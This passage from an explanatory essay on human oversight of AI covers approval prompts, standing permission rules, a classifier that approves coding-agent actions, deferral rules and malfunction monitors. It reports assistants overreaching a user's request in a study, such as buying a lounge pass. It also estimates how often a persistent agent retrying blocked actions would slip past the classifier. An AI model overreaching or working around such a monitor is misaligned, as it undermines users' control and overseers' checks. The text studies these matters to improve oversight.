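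### Approving a plan, or setting rules in advance

A person can approve fewer things if each approval covers more. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The user sees each plan once, in ordinary language, while she is thinking about what she wants. People also reject plans that are safe but clumsy, or that solve the wrong problem, so the difference doesn't show that users catch 13 times as many dangers.

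Approving a plan also leaves the details open. The user in the invoice example would have approved a plan to total the invoices and send the totals to the auditor, but the raw data could still have gone out in the attachment. Plan approval works best for choosing a direction, with separate approval for the few irreversible steps.

Users can also write standing rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

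| How permissions worked | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model passed some actions and sent the rest to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user set standing rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Users could set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions sent to them. The model in the middle row had sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead.

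Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Yan counts any action the task did not call for as overreach, including phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants were glad to let the assistant do. But participants with standing rules also approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They still reported feeling in control, and the ratings did not differ reliably between standing rules and either alternative.

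### Letting a classifier approve the routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most approvals to a program and involves the user only in exceptional cases. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from a later release.

Auto mode permits actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review and reverse. Other actions, including most commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model with more than twenty default rules about what to block. The rules cover irreversible destruction, sending data outside the company, weakening security and interfering with systems that other people use.

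The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second examines only the actions the first flagged and reasons through each one before deciding. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that, on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the second stage cut this to 0.4%.

Adding the second stage also increases the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent did something dangerous that went beyond its instructions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

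In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Wang and colleagues argue that cases like this will always need a person, because no model can work out what the user wanted if she never said it. They are right that the model lacks this information, but a tired user may not notice that the agent needs it, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that she often won't.

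The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision, and keeps out malicious instructions hidden in those files and pages. However, the classifier may lack information about what an existing script does. It could approve the "clean" command that deletes a project's source code for the same reason that a person could. Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier, so their results do not measure the version that Anthropic ships.

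When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over approvals again. If no user is present, the program stops. Harmless work should rarely reach the limit of 20, since at a false-block rate of 0.4% that would take about 5,000 actions.

The limit of three gives less protection against a persistent agent. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier that recognises an action once will probably recognise a close variant. However, a new approach might succeed where the first one failed.

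Users can also reserve certain actions for themselves. One engineer in Vorwerck's profiles reviews everything Claude Code writes about colleagues' code before it goes out, and another has set auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Ten thousand actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. People who catch 13.6% of dangerous actions would miss about 8.6 of the 10. A classifier that catches 89% would miss about 1.1. If it also blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions, it would wrongly block about 40.

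These rates come from different datasets. The 13.6% and 89% come from the commands planted in the testers' sessions, and the 0.4% comes from ordinary work by Anthropic's employees several months earlier. Using the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions would give 1.7 misses instead of 1.1. No one knows how many harmless actions people would wrongly refuse. Users refuse about 3% of prompts, which would be 300 here, but they may refuse for reasons unrelated to danger.

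The example shows why the step after a block matters. Of the roughly 49 actions that the classifier blocks, only about nine are dangerous. If a person had to review each one, more than four in five would be false alarms, and she might soon start approving them without reading. Auto mode avoids most of this by sending the agent back to try something else, so a wrong block usually leads to just one more attempt.

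### Loosening approval in stages

An organisation can also start by having a person approve every action, then require less approval as evidence comes in. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review.

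For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After the 500th patient, doctors check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes the sample as weekly, whereas HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes it as monthly and covering at least 10% of prescriptions.

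The doctor is in the loop only during the first stage. In the second stage, the patient may already be using the cream by the time she reviews the prescription.

The choice of medicines makes this easier to accept. The AI can choose from eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot excludes severe acne, pills and patients with risk factors such as pregnancy. The AI refers patients to a doctor when it is not confident enough to recommend a treatment. A mistake within these limits will usually be mild and reversible. For the same reason, a coding agent can be allowed to edit project files without asking.

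A hundred patients is a small test, however. If the AI made a serious mistake in one prescription out of 200, there would be a 61% chance of no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of none in the first 500. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests help if the cases resemble the patients who sign up.

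Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, set a separate threshold for each class of medicine. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class. Nolla's first 100 patients, if spread evenly over eight medicines, would provide only about 12 cases for each. Counting by class prevents a long run of easy cases in one class from ending review in a harder one.

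A count of patients also doesn't measure how well the AI treated them. Nolla must report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours, along with how often the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI. The agreement rate will mean more if the doctors choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, because people can easily go along with a reasonable suggestion. Utah has approved two more health pilots, for refilling medicines and for pelvic floor therapy, and HealthDay reports that both companies need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

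## Choosing which cases go to a person

The acne software in the Utah pilot refers a patient to a doctor when its confidence is too low to recommend a treatment. Engineers call it deferral when a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. At an approval gate, a person permits or refuses what the system proposes, whereas with deferral the person makes the decision. But the person sees only the cases the system sends, so their usefulness depends on the rule that selects those cases.

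### Weighing an error against a review

The basic rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates it, a classifier should abstain when the expected cost of its answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the bank $1,000 on average and a loan officer's review costs $50. The model should then refer every application where its chance of error is above 5%, since 5% of $1,000 is $50.

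That calculation assumes the officer is never wrong. If she errs in 5% of the cases she reviews, a referral costs $50 for her time plus an expected $50 for her mistakes. The total is $100, so the threshold rises to 10%. In general, the system should refer a case when:

model's chance of error > reviewer's chance of error + (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If the officer tires in the afternoon and errs 15% of the time, the threshold rises to 20%. An application on which the model has a 15% chance of error should go to her in the morning, but the model should decide it in the afternoon, when she is no more accurate than the model and costs $50 more.

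Higher stakes lower the threshold, but never below the officer's own error rate. If an error cost $10,000, the threshold for a fresh officer, who errs 5% of the time, would be 5.5%. The threshold also depends on whose losses the designers count. A bank knows how much it loses on a bad loan, but a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant.

### Estimating whether the reviewer would be right

Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, although a reviewer may be excellent at some cases and poor at others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also considers the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. They describe a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain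 answer. The model should also refer a case it is fairly confident about if the doctor knows that disease very well. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

The same reasoning applies to bias. If a loan officer is too quick to refuse people from one neighbourhood, a less biased model should send her fewer applications from it. (The bank should presumably also do something about the officer.)

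*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors are equally bad and the time and expense of review don't matter, the best rule is to refer a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to get it right. The paper's training method needs past cases that include both the right answer and the person's decision. It adds "defer" to the model's possible answers, then rewards the model in training for choosing the right answer and also for choosing "defer" on cases the person got right.

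A simpler method is to train the model by itself, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. Suppose a loan model can learn to assess either salaried or self-employed applicants well, but not both, and the loan officer is very good at assessing the self-employed. The model may fit both groups poorly if it is trained alone, but if it is trained together with the officer's decisions, it can specialise in salaried applicants and refer the rest to the officer.

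This makes the bank more dependent on that officer. If she leaves and her replacement is poor at judging self-employed applicants, the bank has no good way to assess them, because the model is poor at it too. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since reviewers tend to share some weaknesses. That would reduce the problem but also lose some of the benefit of fitting the model to one person.

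### Tired reviewers and full queues

Most versions of learning to defer assume a person's accuracy is constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead gave the system a running count of the cases the reviewer had already handled. Their simulated reviewers improve as they warm up, then decline. For example, one starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% and falls towards 70%. On four image datasets, their system was more accurate than earlier methods that referred the same share of cases. The reviewers' errors were random and their fatigue followed a known type of curve, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real people.

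Even a fresh reviewer has limited time. Suppose the loan model handles 1,000 applications a day. Its chance of error is 2% on 800 of them, 12% on 100, 20% on 60 and 40% on 40. The costs are the same as before.

| Referral rule | Officer's error rate | Reviews per day | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | – | 0 | $56,000 |
| Refer above 10% | 5% | 200 | $36,000 |
| Refer the riskiest 50 | 5% | 50 | $43,000 |
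| Refer above 10%, officer tired | 15% | 200 | $56,000 |
| Refer above 20%, officer tired | 15% | 40 | $48,000 |

With a limit of 50 reviews, the officer should take the 40 riskiest applications and ten from the 20% group. The limit acts like a higher price for her time. It leaves the 12% group to the model, even though reviewing those applications would save an expected $20 each. A quarter of the reviews produces 65% of the savings. One more review would prevent an expected $150 in errors, so the bank should hire more staff if competent reviews cost less than that.

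If the officer is tired all day and the bank keeps sending her all 200 applications, the bank does no better than it would without her, because her time and mistakes cost as much as it saves from what she catches.

A daily limit is also too crude when cases arrive one at a time. The officer could use up her 50 reviews by eleven o'clock and have none left for a very risky application at noon. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) base the threshold on the number of cases already waiting. They count both the review and the delay it adds for later cases against each referral. The system therefore refers fewer cases as the queue grows, and none once it is full. In their experiments, accounting for the queue mattered only when experts could not keep up with the referrals.

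When the queue for human review is full, the model decides cases that were meant for a person. A bank that promises human review of doubtful applications should instead hold them until a reviewer is free, even though this costs more than letting the model decide.

### Errors the model is confident about

All these rules require a good estimate of the model's chance of error. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is actually wrong, so that it errs in about 10% of the cases to which it assigns a 10% chance of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer, which did better than Chow's rule on satellite-type images of land.

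If a model is wrong about a case but estimates only a 2% chance of error, a system that refers cases to a person when the estimate is above 10% will not refer that one. A more skilled reviewer can't correct the error, because the case never reaches them.

Good calibration on average does not rule this out. The 800 applications with a 2% chance of error should contain about 16 mistakes. Suppose 20 of the applications come from people paid through a new kind of payroll service, and the model gets half of those wrong. If the other 780 contain six mistakes, the total is still 16 and the calibration looks perfect, yet none of the 20 reaches a person. Unfamiliar inputs like these can themselves be a warning sign, but only if something checks for them.

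A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Answers that agree are often right, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

Referral also affects what the system can learn. In the setting Saketos and colleagues study, the system learns whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. If a few early reviews happen to make the model look reliable at some confidence level, the system stops referring those cases and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, they use a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises only as reviews accumulate, so the system refers many cases at first and fewer later. They assume that the experts are always right, so a real system would learn more slowly and pick up some of its reviewers' mistakes.

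A bank could also send the officer a random sample of the applications that the model is confident about. Checking 40 of the 800 each day would cost $2,000 a day. Over 20 working days, the officer would find about 16 mistakes, assuming she recognised them all, and about ten would involve the new payroll service. A list of the mistakes would make that pattern fairly obvious.

### Asking when several answers remain plausible

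*Conformal prediction* uses past results to set the rule for referring cases to a person, and it doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. In one example, a user tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

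The language model lists four possible actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each of the five a probability. The researchers have already collected 400 similar scenarios with known right answers and recorded the probability that the model gave each right answer. If they want the robot to succeed 85% of the time, in the basic method they choose a cut-off that the right answer's probability met in 341 of the 400 scenarios, which is 85% with a small correction for sample size. If the cut-off is 0.2, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

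At least 85% of the time, the right action will then be among those kept, provided that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then keeps more options and asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks, replacing Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5 raised the share of tasks that needed help from 67% to 86%.

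In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of completing 75% of trials. It completed 74% when it could ask for help and 38% when it never asked, but it asked in 92% of trials. A person who gets that many questions may well develop the approval fatigue seen with coding agents. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

The guarantee also holds only on average across scenarios, so the remaining 15% can include confident errors. If the model puts nearly all its probability on the metal bowl, only one option remains and the robot doesn't ask. The basic method also doesn't distinguish a fire in the microwave from bringing someone the wrong drink. A designer would have to set a stricter target for dangerous tasks and accept that the robot will ask more questions.

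### A referral system in breast screening

Swedish radiologists tested a form of referral in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The score determined which women got a second reader, but a radiologist read every examination before a woman was cleared.

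The results on workload and detection come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The remaining results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
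| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in standard screening, with no significant rise in false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is below the preset limit of a 20% increase, but the interval includes no change, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

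AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates work out to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round would probably have caught many of the extra cancers, though finding them earlier may still be a benefit. Others might never have caused harm. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

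In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group were among the 2,875 women with the highest risk score, 10. The 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, which the program rated as low risk, had six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 readings. A health service short of radiologists will be tempted to stop reading those mammograms, but it would then risk missing cancers like those six.

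Radiologists in the trial also saw the risk scores and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the referral rule. The researchers intended the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms about low-risk ones. All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Results elsewhere have been similar in direction. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark found one more cancer per 1,000 women and cut the workload by a third.

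### Whether the person adds accuracy

MASAI compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who didn't. It didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether adding a radiologist improved on the AI's own results.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

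In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. The AI also classified birds with 73% accuracy, but people reached 81%, and the two together reached 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This seems plausible, but they did not test it.

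Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an automated update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds much the same. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The comparison is also demanding, since a hospital choosing between a doctor and a program doesn't know in advance which will do better.

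One reason people fail to improve on a good model is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than in real use, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias but not how often it affects them in a clinic.

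An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that had failed to flag them. This matters for referral because a low risk score also gives people a reason to look less carefully. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice.

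People can also trust a machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Something similar may have happened in a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez reviews. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The trial didn't measure why access to GPT-4 helped the doctors so little.

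Some recent experiments are more encouraging. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. Those who received a language model's recommendation, based on a standard optimisation method, scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people with the optimisation method alone, and the language model without a person. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics that looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. Researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its reports from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

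A reviewer who is less accurate on average than the model, because she makes a few more small mistakes, could still be worth involving if she prevents a rare disaster. But she has to recognise the disaster, and the mammogram experiments suggest that people find this hardest when a machine has confidently reported that nothing is wrong.

Referral should work better when the reviewer has something the model lacks. In Madras and colleagues' example, the doctor can order more tests. Similarly, a loan officer can phone an applicant's employer. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although this finding was exploratory and may be explained by other features of the experiments. As models improve, a loan officer who only rereads the same application will outperform the model less often. The bank would do better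 to give her time to make the phone call and to withhold the model's answer until she has recorded her own.

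## Detecting that the system has malfunctioned

Referring uncertain cases to a person does not catch the mistakes a model makes confidently. A monitor, which is a person or separate program that watches the system for signs of malfunction, is meant to find those mistakes.

A monitor at the bank could check the loan model's inputs, such as the date on each credit history, or its internal signals, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. It could also track outputs, such as the share of applications approved each hour, or effects, such as whether borrowers repay. Effects are usually the best evidence that something has gone wrong, but also the slowest to appear. If the credit feed freezes, the bank could detect it within minutes from the dates and within hours from the approval rate, but missed repayments would take months to show up.

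Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which a monitor can also read. Google monitors both the reasoning and the actions of its Gemini 4 Argon model and has a dedicated team to respond to alerts. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the company's safety report, Google considers monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques.

### Fixed limits and sanity checks

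The simplest way to detect a malfunction is to set limits that no correct answer should cross. Kieseberg and colleagues give the example of a program that diagnoses testicular cancer in a biological woman. Setting other limits requires knowledge of the business. Traffic on a telephone network, for example, depends on weekdays, holidays and events, so a volume that is normal on a Monday may be a warning sign on a public holiday.

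Sanity checks catch broken sensors, wrong units, corrupted files and absurd answers, but they miss every error that stays within their limits. If a faulty loan model approves every application for $9,000, a cap of $50,000 per loan will never stop it. A limit on the hourly approval rate might, but the bank then has to decide where to set it. If the bank usually approves 60% of applications, an alarm at 65% will go off in many ordinary weeks, while one at 95% will miss most faults.

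### A simpler model as a check

Kieseberg and colleagues consider sanity checks rather static. They propose a second model, a "corrective model", that could set the limits case by case, perhaps with less data or simpler features than the main model. The bank's corrective model could estimate the risk of default from income, existing debts and the size of the loan. If the main model estimates the risk at 2% and the corrective model estimates it at 30%, the monitor raises an alarm.

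Comparing the main model's estimates with a simple model's catches faults in anything the two models don't share. A frozen credit feed would distort the main model's estimates but not the simple model's, provided the simple model gets its figures elsewhere. The comparison misses errors too subtle for the simple model to reveal.

The simple model also raises false alarms in the cases where the complex model is most useful. A newly qualified surgeon with a low salary and large student debts may be an excellent borrower, but the simple model will flag her application every time. The bank pays for the complex model because it handles such cases better, so the bank can limit alarms to large disagreements between the two models.

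### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can also measure how far each new input lies from the data the model learned from, and raise an alarm if the input is farther away than, say, 99% of ordinary inputs. This would catch mud on a camera lens, or the new payroll service whose customers the loan model confidently misjudged. It would probably miss the frozen feed, because last week's credit histories look ordinary.

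A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Newer robots, which follow spoken or written instructions, often face tasks that were not in their training. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting robot failures, argues that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive for these robots. The paper scores detectors by how often they rate a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing would score 50%. A version of RND, a detector based on unfamiliarity, averaged 75% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 66% on new ones.

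### Learning blind spots from corrections

Some inputs look familiar to the system only because it can't detect what is different about them. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (Matheson, 2019) describes a driverless car whose sensors cannot distinguish an ambulance with flashing lights from a large white car. The car wouldn't pull over for the ambulance, and a test for unfamiliar inputs would find nothing unusual.

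Ramya Ramakrishnan and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft developed a way to find such blind spots. They first train the system in simulation. A person then watches it act in the real world and takes over when it makes a mistake or is about to. Each takeover marks the system's behavior in that situation as unacceptable, while each decision not to intervene is treated as a sign that the behavior was acceptable. The person can also do the task herself while the system compares her actions with what it would have done.

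The system can't distinguish the ambulance from the white cars, so it treats them as one situation with contradictory labels, perhaps nine "acceptable" and one "unacceptable". A majority vote would label this situation safe and, because mistakes are rare, would do the same for almost every other situation.

The researchers instead used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a crowdsourcing method for combining unreliable answers from many workers. The algorithm estimates the mix of labels that blind spots and safe situations each tend to produce, then uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each situation is a blind spot. A situation in which the system acted correctly 90% of the time can still count as a blind spot. When the system later encounters a situation that is likely to be a blind spot, it can ask a person what to do.

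The method doesn't help the car recognise ambulances, so the car would have to request help beside every large white vehicle. That might be tolerable on an empty road but not in a city. A better sensor would solve the problem, and engineers can use the map of blind spots to find where they need one. The method also misses mistakes that the person overlooks and situations that never arose while she was watching. The researchers tested it on video games with a simulated human, not with a real supervisor, whose attention might wander.

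### Disagreement between models

Engineers can train several models separately and raise an alarm when their answers differ. The models tend to disagree only where the training data left the answer open, so disagreement can reveal those cases, as well as damage to one of the models. It doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models learned from the same data. If a bank's records wrongly show that nurses rarely repay loans, five models trained on those records will all refuse to lend to nurses.

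A single model can also be inconsistent with itself. A robot's policy, the software that chooses its movements, often plans a short sequence of movements, carries out some of them and then plans again. Successive plans overlap, and if they conflict where they overlap, the robot may be about to act erratically.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel that makes this comparison. Its designers need only a description of the task and recordings of successful runs, so nobody has to collect examples of failure. Sentinel also has a vision-language model answer questions about video of the robot to judge whether the task is progressing. This second check matters because a robot can fail while acting consistently, for instance by repeatedly wiping the same clean patch of table.

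*ActProbe* (2026) reports that the size of a robot's planned movements and their consistency over time are enough to predict failures. That seems optimistic as a general claim, since both measures may look normal when a robot smoothly puts a cup on the wrong shelf.

### Comparing effects with predictions

If a system predicts what its actions will do, a monitor can compare the prediction with the result. When a robot closes its gripper on a cup, its fingers should stop a cup's width apart. If they touch, the robot has missed. Or suppose the bank's model predicts that 30 of this month's 1,000 borrowers will miss their first payment. Chance alone would rarely push the number above about 45, so 60 missed payments would be strong evidence of a fault.

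This comparison can catch almost any kind of fault, including those nobody anticipated, as long as the fault changes something the bank measures. It misses harm that nobody measures, such as the refusal of applicants who would have repaid. It also catches faults late, because the bank will have made another month of bad loans before the first payments fall due.

In some systems, a late alarm is useless. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) explain in *Human-AI Safety* that an action can look harmless and still make a later failure unavoidable. They give the example of a car that accelerates towards stopped traffic, which doesn't cause a collision immediately but soon makes one impossible to prevent by braking. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, so a monitor that detects the danger 50 metres from the traffic is too late to prevent a crash.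 Bajcsy and Fisac therefore argue that designers should link detection closely to an automatic response, such as braking or switching to a backup controller.

A monitor can predict an action's effects and judge them before the robot acts. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two monitors. One estimates from the current camera image how likely the robot is to fail. The other uses the image and the robot's next planned movements to predict the resulting situation and estimate its risk. An alarm goes off if either estimate crosses its threshold.

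Both monitors learn from recordings of successful and failed runs. The training assigns each failed run a risk that rises steadily from zero at the start to one at the end. This is crude, but it saves a great deal of labour because nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the planned movements mattered by giving the predicting monitor movements from a different run of the same task. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes it did not flag) fell from 76% to 67%, so the monitor was using the planned movements as well as the picture.

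### How well the robot detectors work

The detector in *SAFE* reads a robot policy's internal signals. When a policy was failing, these signals tended to fall in the same region, even across different tasks. A small network trained to recognise this region scored 81% on familiar kinds of task and 78% on new ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. It added less than a millisecond to each decision. The drop on new tasks is much smaller than RND's, but the detector needs access to the policy's internals, which the buyer of a commercial product may not have. It also learns from past failures, so it could miss new kinds of failure.

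Liu and colleagues compared several detectors on the same recordings of simulated robots. In the set shown here, the robot succeeded in 80% of runs. The detection and false-alarm rates are calculated from their published averages. A missed failure counts as an alarm at the end of the run.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average point of first alarm in failed runs |
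|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | Uncertainty in the policy's actions | 99% | 93% | 16% of the way through |
| STAC | Inconsistency among sampled actions | 94% | 79% | 24% |
| RND | Unfamiliar observations | 84% | 9% | 41% |
| SAFE (simpler version) | The policy's internal signals | 84% | 11% | 38% |
| ReAP | Camera images and planned actions | 78% | 5% | 40% |

Diff-DAgger raised the earliest alarms and caught nearly every failure, but only because it raised an alarm in almost every run. With a different robot policy, a detector called FIPER gave false alarms in only 7% of successful runs, but in failed runs its first alarm came, on average, 81% of the way through. ReAP scored best in all four sets of simulated tasks on a measure that rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. The best detector for a particular robot depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. For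 a robot that handles glassware, RND might be a better choice than ReAP because RND caught more failures.

Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80%. The researchers recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, which allowed a fair comparison between detectors but did not test whether stopping at the alarm would have prevented damage to the plates.

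### Where to set the alarm

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. If the score is a reliable probability, the best threshold can be calculated from how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Suppose the probability of a malfunction is *p*. Raising an alarm risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

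*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If checking a sound loan costs the bank $50 and missing a faulty one costs $5,000, the threshold is 50 ÷ 5,050, or about 1%. If the two errors cost the same, it is 50%.

Here, the cost of a miss is the harm that an alarm would have prevented. If a warning comes too late to save more than $1,000 of the $5,000, the threshold rises to almost 5%. Under this formula, an early alarm therefore requires less evidence than a late one, although a late alarm may still be worth having if it prevents the next loss.

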